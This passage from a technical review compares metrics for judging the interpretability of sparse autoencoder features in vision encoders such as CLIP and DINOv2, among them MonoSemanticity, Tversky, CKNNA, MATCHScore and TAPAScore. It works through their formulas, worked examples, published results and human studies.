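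Qin and colleagues use a variant that counts every image with an activation above 0.001 and compares whole images. Comparing each pair separately would be slow for a feature with thousands of images, but the average cosine similarity over all pairs equals (n‖v̄‖² − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of images and v̄ is the average of the judge's vectors after scaling each to length 1.

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Mateusz Pach and colleagues. It includes all images but weights each pair by its activations:

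MS = Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢaⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) / Σᵢ<ⱼ aᵢaⱼ

The activations aᵢ are first rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which gives 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in the example. The weighted average over the three pairs with non-zero weight is then (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.16 × 0.3)/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.64. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give 0.125 here, and less with every inactive picture added. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00 for sparse latents, so they must have divided by the total weight.

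Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, propose a score that needs no judge. It follows a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which two objects are similar if they share many features and differ in few. If Bᵢ is the set of latents active on image i, the similarity of two images is

|Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| / (|Bᵢ ∩ Bⱼ| + α|Bᵢ \ Bⱼ| + β|Bⱼ \ Bᵢ|)

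The last two terms count the latents active on only one of the images. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the similarity is the number of latents active on both images divided by the number active on at least one. A latent's Tversky score is the average similarity over at most 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

A latent counts as active only above its mean activation in the training data. If the four pictures are the training data, the wheel latent's mean is 1.0, and the clock's activation is too low to count. That leaves the bicycle and the motorbike, which share three of four latents, for a score of 0.75. If any positive activation counted, the clock would share two of four latents with the bicycle and two of five with the motorbike, and the score would fall to (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.40)/3 = 0.55.

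### Sparse latents and ordinary neurons

Pach and colleagues used MS to compare the original neurons of a CLIP ViT-L with the latents of SAEs trained on its image vectors. The table shows results for the last layer and one type of SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with about 20 active latents per image.

| Units | Average MS, DINOv2 as judge | Average MS, CLIP as judge | Highest MS, DINOv2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
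| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same width | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Even at the same width, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original neurons. However, the neurons' scores hardly vary, which limits what this comparison can show. With DINOv2 as the judge, they averaged 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. A dense neuron has some value for every image, and rescaling puts most of these values well above zero, so almost every pair of images gets a substantial weight. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of any two images in the dataset. The CLIP column supports this explanation, since Qin and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.485 over ImageNet with CLIP as the judge. MS therefore can't show whether the images that most strongly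 activate an ordinary neuron have something in common.

The highest score also favours wide SAEs, because the maximum over 49,152 latents tends to be higher than the maximum over 768. The average score is a better guide, and it was lower for the widest SAE than for the narrowest.

Sparsity had a larger effect. With one active latent per image, the average MS was 0.37, but the SAE explained only 31.3% of the variance. With 50 active latents, the score fell to 0.07 and the explained variance rose to 74.9%.

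Pach and colleagues tested whether people agree with the score. They showed 71 participants 1,000 pairs of image grids, each containing the 16 images that most activated one unit, and asked which grid looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. The units came from CLIP itself and from SAEs on CLIP and SigLIP.

| Difference in MS | Agreement, DINOv2 as judge | Agreement, CLIP as judge |
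|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100% | 100% |

The columns group the same pairs by their difference under DINOv2. The main text gives 93.5% rather than 100% for the largest differences, but the trend is the same. For small differences, agreement was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so MS can't reliably rank two latents with similar scores. The question people answered was also very close to what the score computes. The study shows that MS predicts which images look alike to people, but it doesn't show whether people could name the concept or tell which new images would activate the latent.

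### Results for the Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński developed their score because the value of MS depends on the judge. Some encoders are anisotropic, meaning their vectors point in broadly similar directions even for unrelated images. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. When they scored the same SAEs with each model as the judge, MS was highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

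This is a good reason not to compare scores from different judges. It matters less when one judge scores all the latents, because adding the same amount to every similarity doesn't change their order. In most of their experiments, Filus and Pokuciński used each model to judge its own SAEs, so some of the differences they found between models came from the judges. Using one judge for all three models would have reduced this problem.

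For SAEs on DINOv3, the Tversky score ranked latents similarly to MS, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations. For CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Where the two scores disagreed, the Tversky score sometimes fit the example images better. One DINOv3 latent responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The first had a Tversky score of 0.12 and the second 0.05, while MS was about 0.3 for both and higher for the second.

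They also tested whether SAEs with higher scores make it easier to remove a concept. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's codes, zeroed the latents with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy fell for that class. The table shows the correlation between this drop and the SAE's average score, across 18 SAEs per model.

| Model | Tversky, 1 latent removed | MS, 1 latent removed | Tversky, 4 latents removed | MS, 4 latents removed |
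|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score did better than MS for CLIP but worse for the other two models. Neither score had a significant correlation for CLIP when 16 or more latents were removed.

Sparsity could explain part of these correlations. If two images each have ten active latents and share only one, their similarity is 1/19 ≈ 0.05. With 64 active latents each, it is 1/127 ≈ 0.008. The Tversky score therefore tends to be higher for sparser codes, even if their latents are no more coherent. Removing one latent also deletes a larger share of a code with ten active latents than of one with 64. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents would separate these effects from monosemanticity.

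### Where the scores mislead

A latent that responds to a single concept can score low if the concept appears in very different images. Suppose a latent for round things is equally active on six pictures, including a wheel, an orange and a clock, and every pair has a similarity of 0.3. Both Clarity and MS are then 0.30. If another latent responds equally to three parrots and three rulers, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between groups, both scores are (6 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.1)/15 = 0.38, which is higher even though this latent mixes two concepts. The Tversky score can have the same problem, because an orange and a wheel may share no active latent except the one for roundness.

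Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that Clarity is low for very abstract concepts. They also define a polysemanticity score, for which they divide the images into two clusters, add up the vectors in each and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. The score is 0.88 for parrots and rulers, and 0.44 for the round things when they are split into two groups of three. Using both scores would separate these two latents, although a broad concept with two visually distinct kinds of examples could still look polysemantic.

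A latent's breadth can strongly affect its MS, as Pach and colleagues found in an experiment on photographs of animals and plants. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with five nested levels, sized to match the number of groups at successive levels of biological classification. Average MS rose from 0.06 for the three broadest latents to 0.24 at the narrowest level. The broad latents may have mixed unrelated things or represented real but varied groups, and either could produce a low MS.

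None of the three scores measures how many examples of a concept a latent misses, so a very narrow latent can score well. A latent that responds only to two almost identical photographs of one parrot would score close to 1 on all three, even if it missed every other parrot. Such latents could explain some of the perfect scores in the widest SAEs. Feature splitting and absorption can also raise the scores. If a "dog" latent stops responding to Dalmatians, its remaining images become more alike, even though it now detects dogs less reliably.

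The images that activate a latent most strongly can also be misleading. For example, a latent might respond at full strength to ten similar pictures, with a pairwise similarity of 0.8, and at a tenth of that strength to 1,000 unrelated pictures, each with a similarity of 0.1 to every other picture. Clarity is 0.80 for the top ten and about 0.10 for all the images. MS gives each weakly activating image little weight, but there are so many that the score is still only 0.11. An observer who looked only at the top ten would see a clean concept and miss 99% of the images that activate the latent.

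Real latents often have this pattern. In the SAEs that Jacquier and colleagues trained on a supervised ViT, with no penalty and K = 32, class purity was 24.4% when all of a latent's images counted equally and 41.7% when stronger activations counted more. With K = 128, the figures were 6.5% and 22.4%. Jacquier and colleagues also showed images from the top, middle and bottom of a latent's activation range, which is a simple way to check whether the images that activate it weakly are mixed.

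The judge can also hide errors. If it gives huskies and wolves nearly the same vector, a latent that responds to both scores as high as one that responds only to wolves. Such errors are especially likely to go unnoticed when the judge is the model under study, because its latents can't separate what the model doesn't distinguish. Pach and colleagues reduced this risk by using DINOv2, which learned without captions, to judge CLIP's latents. Qin and colleagues used the original CLIP to judge both Sparse CLIP and SAEs trained on CLIP, so their judge and the models it scored had learned from similar captions.

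The Tversky score has this problem too, even though it uses no outside model. It compares images using the SAE's own latents, which can capture only what the original model represents. Many latents can also fire together by accident, without any shared meaning. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for this by measuring how much the original model's vectors vary among the images that activate a latent, which again relies on an embedding model, though not an outside one.

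Comparing whole images is also a problem because a latent for small road signs may correctly detect them on a city street, on a forest road and in a desert, but the judge compares everything else in the pictures too. Cropping to the right region helps, but the method may not find it, since some DINOv2 latents are active everywhere except on the object they depend on.

### Thresholds and inactive features

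The threshold determined whether the clock counted, which changed the wheel latent's Clarity from 0.80 to 0.47. Qin and colleagues chose a low threshold to include more features. The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the activations. If the code were ten times as large and the atoms one-tenth as large, activations that were originally 0.0005 would exceed the threshold of 0.001 and count.

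Their variant also leaves out features with fewer than two activating images. A feature with exactly two is scored from a single pair. The exclusion can favour a mostly inactive dictionary. A dictionary with 100 of its 1,000 latents active at a Clarity of 0.60 has a higher average than one with all 1,000 active at 0.55, although the second has ten times as many usable features. If inactive latents counted as zero, the averages would be 0.06 and 0.55. Qin and colleagues therefore report the share of active features alongside Clarity.

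Filus and Pokuciński define the Tversky score of an inactive latent as zero but leave such latents out of their averages. In one comparison of BLIP2 SAEs with 11,264 latents each, only 630 latents exceeded their activation thresholds on the test images with TopK (K = 10), compared with 9,104 with BatchTopK. Including the inactive latents would divide the TopK average by about 18 and the BatchTopK average by only 1.2. This affects how to interpret their finding that TopK SAEs with K = 10 score well. An average over active latents describes the features someone would find when reading codes, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the whole dictionary.

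### Comparing neighbourhoods when there is no decoder

Qin and colleagues point out that reconstruction error and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) don't apply to Sparse CLIP, because it has no decoder and so produces no reconstruction to compare with the original activation. One could train a decoder afterwards to recover an earlier layer, but a high error might only mean that the encoder had discarded information that Sparse CLIP's loss doesn't require it to keep.

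Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), from work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, compares two representations without reconstructing either. It measures how far images that are close together in one are also close together in the other. The following form is from *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on how fine-tuning makes models forget. X and Y hold the two sets of vectors, with one row per image. After centring, K and L are the tables of inner products between images, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Then

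CKNNA = Σ αᵢⱼKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ αᵢⱼKᵢⱼ² · Σ αᵢⱼLᵢⱼ²)

where αᵢⱼ is 1 if images i and j are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both representations, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two pairs of images meet this condition, with inner products of 3 and 1 in the original vectors and 2 and 2 in the sparse codes. CKNNA is then (3 × 2 + 1 × 2)/√((9 + 1)(4 + 4)) = 0.89. If a third pair is close in the original but not in the codes, α removes it from the whole formula and CKNNA stays at 0.89. If each sum in the denominator instead covered all the neighbours in its own representation, and each had one extra pair with an inner product of 2, the value would fall to 8/√(14 × 12) = 0.62. Results are therefore comparable only if they come from formulas that treat lost neighbours in the same way.

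Zaigrajew and colleagues used CKNNA to compare SAE codes with the CLIP vectors they encode, and it ranked the SAEs differently from FVU.

| SAE on CLIP ViT-L/14 | FVU | CKNNA |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.781 |
| TopK, K = 64 | 0.172 | 0.762 |
| TopK, K = 256 | 0.011 | 0.874 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.002 | 0.848 |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small limits | 0.007 | 0.809 |

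The Matryoshka SAE paper describes CKNNA as showing the strength of its design, but TopK with K = 256 had the highest CKNNA, even though its FVU was more than five times that of the best Matryoshka SAE. An SAE can reconstruct vectors accurately even if its code changes which images are neighbours, because the decoder may undo the change.

For a sparsely trained encoder, one could use CKNNA to compare its output with that of a dense encoder trained on the same data. A low value would show that the two group images differently, but not which grouping is better. CKNNA can't measure how readable the features are. Like a contrastive loss, it stays the same when all the codes are rotated, even if the rotation mixes every concept across all the coordinates. An SAE may also preserve neighbourhoods without having learned anything. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept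 Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) found higher CKNNA for an untrained SAE than for trained ones, and little difference between them in MS.

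## Tests with annotations, edited images and human observers

The images that activate a feature can look alike without matching any concept a person would name. Researchers test whether a feature matches a concept by comparing it with labels people have given images, editing one thing in an image to see which features change, or asking people what the feature responds to.

### Comparing units with labelled regions

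In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues scored the units of convolutional networks against a fixed list of concepts. They merged several datasets into one, called Broden, with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of these labels mark exact regions of an image.

For each unit, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold and compared it with the labelled region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), summed over all relevant images:

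IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region

If a unit marks 60 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 100 and they share 40, the IoU is 40/(60 + 100 − 40) = 0.33. A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector. The 0.04 limit is harder to reach than it seems because each unit marks only about 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of positions, even a unit that marks only positions within the concept can't get much above 0.5/5 = 0.10.

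A unit can score well only if its concept is on the list. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early units respond to. One unit that people had labelled "windows" best matched the texture "chequered".

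Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are more interpretable than arbitrary directions in the activation space. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and scored the rotated coordinates. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A later layer could undo the rotation and classify images exactly as before, so accuracy doesn't show whether single coordinates have a meaning. A longer follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), likewise concludes that units are more interpretable than one would expect of arbitrary coordinates.

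### Matching several latents to one annotation

Klotz and colleagues apply this approach to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using two annotated datasets. CUB has photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of objects. For each image, they use only whether an attribute or object is present, not where it is, and count a latent as active if its activation is above zero.

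To compare a latent with an attribute, they use the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of activating images that have the attribute) with recall R (the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent). Precision has more weight in the related F0.5 score:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

F0.5 = 1.25PR/(0.25P + R)

Feature splitting can give a good SAE a low score if each attribute may match only one latent. Suppose that images 1 to 4 of eight show birds with striped breasts, and that an SAE has three relevant latents:

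| Latent | Active on images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fine streaks | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| B, broad bands | 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C, patterned plumage | 1 to 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Klotz and colleagues build a group of latents with a greedy algorithm called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Pick the latent that best matches the images still to be explained, for example by F0.5.
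2. Remove the images on which it is active from those still to be explained.
3. Treat the group as active wherever at least one of its latents is active.
4. Repeat until the group's F1 score stops improving or the group reaches its maximum size, usually three.

In the example, the algorithm first picks A, which ties with B. Images 3 and 4 remain, and B matches them perfectly. Together, A and B are active on exactly the four striped birds, so their F1 score is 1.0. If the algorithm chose by F1 instead, it would pick C first. No striped birds would then remain, and the score would stay at 0.80. Precision therefore deserves more weight when several latents can jointly represent a concept.

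MATCHScore is the average F1 score of these groups over all attributes. The paper's formula combines latents with AND, which would give A and B a score of 0 because they are never active together, but the algorithm uses OR, as here.

Because a large dictionary offers more chances for accidental matches, Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. They found that half of the CUB attributes needed no more than five latents when the algorithm could use up to 20. Few needed more than ten, and they doubt that an SAE has properly learned an attribute that needs so many.

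The matching method deliberately ignores activation strength, so a latent that responds weakly to dogs and strongly to horses counts as active on both and has low precision for horses. An alternative method that used the strengths did worse on CUB at every dictionary size but was competitive on COCO for small and medium dictionaries.

A low score can also come from the labels. For "striped breast", one of the images that most activated the matched latents was clearly mislabelled. For "orange upperparts", the latents responded to orange birds in general, including those that are orange only underneath.

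### Editing one attribute

A latent can match a label well because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled object. For the COCO label "sports ball", the four images that most activated one matched latent were all related to tennis, but one of them showed no ball. To test whether the latent responds to the ball or the tennis court, researchers need two images that differ only in whether the ball is present.

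Klotz and colleagues created such pairs with Flux2, an image-editing model. In synCUB, they changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, and prompted the model to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. In synCOCO, they removed one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because many would look out of place, such as a car where a table had stood.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
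|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects edited | 43 | 79 |

An image classifier flagged doubtful edits, and four of the researchers checked them by hand. For synCOCO, they also checked every unflagged pair and rejected 36% of these, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They didn't check every unflagged pair in synCUB, but they rejected 10.7% of 150 such pairs in a blind check, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged edits in that dataset may be faulty.

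The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched latents respond to these edits. For the attribute that the edit adds, a pair counts as +1 if the group of latents switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The average over all pairs is Δadd. The same calculation for the attribute that the edit removes gives Δrem, which should be negative. Then

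TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose that ten edits turn a solid breast into a striped one:

| Group of latents | Switches on | Switches off | No change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to "striped" | 7 pairs | 1 pair | 2 pairs | Δadd = 0.6 |
| Matched to "solid" | 1 pair | 5 pairs | 4 pairs | Δrem = −0.4 |

The TAPAScore is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the maximum is 2. On synCOCO, Δadd is always zero and the maximum is 1, so scores on the two datasets aren't directly comparable.

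"No change" can have several causes. A group may already have been active before the edit, perhaps because it responds to the bird's species. One latent in the "solid" group may stay active after the others have switched off. An activation may fall from 5 to 0.1, which the score ignores. If the matching step picked the wrong latents, TAPAScore is low even when another latent responds perfectly.

Image editing may also change more than the researchers intended, so Klotz and colleagues measured how often latents matched to unedited attributes switched on or off. The average rate was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB. They consider this low, but in the bird images of synCUB about one in five groups of latents changed when it shouldn't have. Some of these changes are unsurprising, since attributes such as "yellow throat" and "yellow crown" can share a latent. Random switching in both directions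 would largely cancel out in TAPAScore, so it can't easily explain a high score.

### Comparing trained and untrained autoencoders

A useful measure of interpretability should give a trained SAE a better score than an untrained one. Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, using four designs and six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. They compared the CLIP SAEs with an untrained TopK SAE and with random activations.

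Besides their own scores, Filus and Pokuciński tested CKNNA, which compares neighbourhoods of images, and the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which compares the images that activate a latent. They also tested the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) from *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025), a paper on language models. Computing FMS requires training a classifier to predict a labelled concept from the latents. The score is high if accuracy depends on a single latent, so that removing it lowers accuracy a lot and adding others raises it only a little. Filus and Pokuciński consider the need for labels the main drawback of FMS, and MATCHScore also needs them.

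| Measure | Untrained SAE, compared with trained SAEs | Random activations, compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| MS | little difference | little difference |
| FMS | little difference on CUB, clear difference on COCO | little difference on CUB, clear difference on COCO |
| CKNNA | much higher | lower |
| MATCHScore | clearly lower | clearly lower |
| TAPAScore | close to zero | close to zero |

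Only MATCHScore and TAPAScore separated trained SAEs from both alternatives on both datasets. The result for CKNNA may be correct, because random weights can preserve which images are close together, but it means that a high CKNNA isn't evidence that an SAE has learned readable features. The result for MS is more worrying because many papers use MS as such evidence. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged MS over all latents, although it was designed to score them one by one. An average can hide a group of very good latents among many mediocre ones.

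Telling a trained SAE from an untrained one is also a fairly easy test. A harder test is to tell it from the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They tried to change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. TAPAScore measures how latents respond to edited inputs, so this result may not carry over, but the same kind of partly random SAE would be a good test of the metric.

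### Larger dictionaries and edited images

On COCO, SAEs trained on CLIP matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew, but the gains levelled off at about 512 to 1,024 latents. TAPAScore then fell for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and for JumpReLU SAEs at 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents but scored lower overall.

On CUB, TopK showed the widest gap between the two measures. Its match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. BatchTopK matched best at 512 latents and Matryoshka at 256, and TAPAScore followed a similar course for both. These two dictionaries have fewer latents than CLIP's vectors have dimensions, whereas under the superposition hypothesis they should have more.

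One cause may be overfitting. CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs, and larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately on new bird pictures. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since reconstruction on COCO kept improving while TAPAScore fell. Another possible cause is splitting. If a large dictionary divides "striped breast" among ten narrow latents and the match includes only three, an edited bird may activate one of the other seven.

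The decline was weaker for SAEs trained on DINOv2, and for Matryoshka SAEs on synCUB the largest dictionaries had the highest TAPAScore. The advice to use moderate dictionary sizes therefore applies mainly to CLIP and to datasets of this kind. Klotz and colleagues' claim that matching and response to edits largely agree holds for the birds, where the two scores rise together across SAEs, but not for synCOCO, where the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents. A good match on synCOCO is therefore little help in predicting how an SAE will respond to edits.

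A linear probe trained for each attribute on the original vectors served as a reference. On CUB, all the SAEs scored well below these probes, so the vectors contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few latents. The comparison isn't quite even, because a probe can weight every dimension separately, while the matching algorithm can choose at most three latents. But someone who wants to detect a known attribute and has labels for it should probably train a probe.

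### Why forced-choice tests mislead

Annotations can't show whether people understand a feature that doesn't match any annotated concept. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and their colleagues tested whether people understood a unit by showing them images that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time on average.

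Colin and colleagues suspected that people could succeed by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show corn, and one of the new images also shows corn, the other is probably the right answer. To check, they replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000, which give little information about the unit. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for a ResNet-50 and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for a ViT-B/32.

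In the original study, the ResNet scored 83% and the ViT 80%. After subtracting these new baselines, Colin and colleagues find the ViT ahead, by about 26 points to 23. But the reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. As a share of the possible gain over the baseline, the ResNet reaches (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 58% and the ViT (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 57%, which is practically a tie. With either correction, the original three-point difference can't show which model is easier to understand.

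### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which participants had no wrong answers to eliminate. They used SAE features from six vision transformers and selected them with the same 559 ImageNet pictures for every model. For each picture, they took the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, which gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

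Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. Colin and colleagues call the resulting score localizability. To calculate it, they let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and p_μ the share of pixels below the heatmap's mean:

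score = 0.5 · p/p_μ if p < p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ)/(1 − p_μ) otherwise

If 80% of a map's pixels are below its mean, a click on a pixel that ranks above 95% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875, and a click on one that ranks above 40% scores 0.25. A click at the mean always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance, but random clicks on this map would average 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.35. This average is lower for more concentrated features, so random clicking doesn't favour features that respond in a small area.

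In the second task, participants described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between the description and crops around the strongest response in the nine pictures, with a chance level of 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table shows localizability multiplied by 100. The main analysis uses heatmaps from a method called RISE. The second column gives the scores for the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC.

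| Encoder | Localizability, RISE | Localizability, HSIC | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

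The supervised ViT-B, which learned from class labels, did better than all four newer models of the same size on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Similarly, Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that AlexNets trained without labels developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The size of the gap is less certain, because ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points with RISE but by only 1.4 with HSIC, and the smaller supervised model falls behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP do worst with either method.

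People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest localizability and agreement. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). A researcher who finds a few heatmaps convincing may therefore be wrong about what the features mean.

### What predicts readable features

In the same study, Colin and colleagues looked for model properties that correlate with these scores. The table shows the correlations across the six encoders.

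| Property of the encoder | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation on ADE20K | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of the features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Broad similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine similarity judgements (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |

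Features were easier to understand in models whose features respond in small areas of the image, and in models that agree with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Agreement on fine visual differences didn't help. On a second dataset of broad judgements, the correlations were also positive (0.60 to 0.71) but not statistically significant.

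Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, so values such as −0.77 are also compatible with a real tradeoff. The safer conclusion is that higher accuracy didn't bring more readable features. DINOv3, whose training explicitly promotes local features, is encouraging because it is among the most capable of the six and its clicks score almost nine points higher than DINOv2's.

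The link with locality also calls for some caution, because the researchers measured locality on the same heatmaps that they showed to participants, used to score clicks and used to choose the crops for plausibility. Agreement between descriptions depends least on the heatmaps, because its score compares only people's words. Its correlation with locality was 0.82, just above the limit for significance.

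All these results depend on both the encoder and its SAE, so a low score could mean that the encoder's features are hard to understand, or that a TopK SAE with 38 active latents per patch describes them badly. Reconstruction quality doesn't explain the order of the models, since the SAEs for the two supervised ViTs reconstruct almost equally well but differ by 5.7 points in localizability. Other SAE designs or dictionary sizes might still change the order. The choice of features may also favour the supervised models, because it relies on ImageNet classification, a task close to the one they were trained for.

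### Replacing the participants with a language model

Human studies are expensive, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tried to automate them in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and let a captioning model describe every square. A language model reads the captions and activations from five images and names the latent's concept. It then uses that concept to predict the activations for the squares of five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The autointerpretability score (AIS) is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

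In one test, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score depends on what the squares show. The evidence that it agrees with human judgement is limited. Sixteen people did the same task for two latents, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

Chiaburu and colleagues compared common measures over 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset. AIS and MS were not correlated, and they ranked the SAE designs differently. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, AIS was lowest for the TopK SAE, while MS was lowest for an SAE based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time.

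Problems with MS may partly explain the correlations. MS was highest for the SAE with about half its latents active and lowest for the one with only 0.8% active, whereas earlier work on CLIP found that sparser codes score higher. The formula as printed in the original MS paper divides by the number of image pairs, and one would expect this pattern if the researchers used it. The correlations also combine different datasets. MS was always highest on CUB, where every picture shows a bird, so some of the variation in MS comes from the pictures rather than the latents.

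### Applying the tests to sparsely trained encoders

The researchers designed these tests for ordinary networks and SAEs, but most would also work on an encoder such as Sparse CLIP, whose own output is sparse. The rotation test from Network Dissection would be especially informative because, according to the theory of non-negative contrastive learning, training with a ReLU gives the coordinates a meaning that a rotation destroys. A random rotation should therefore sharply reduce the number of coordinates that match a concept in Sparse CLIP but make little difference in dense CLIP. Sparse CLIP has only one vector per image, so researchers would have to use labels for whole images or create heatmaps by hiding parts of the picture.

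MATCHScore can be applied to Sparse CLIP because it requires only a list of each image's active features. But with 55,296 features and a few thousand bird photographs, many features would match an attribute by chance. An encoder with random weights would be too easy to beat as a baseline, since even the untrained SAE in the original test receives its input from a trained CLIP. A fairer baseline would project dense CLIP's vectors onto 55,296 random directions and keep the same number active as in Sparse CLIP.

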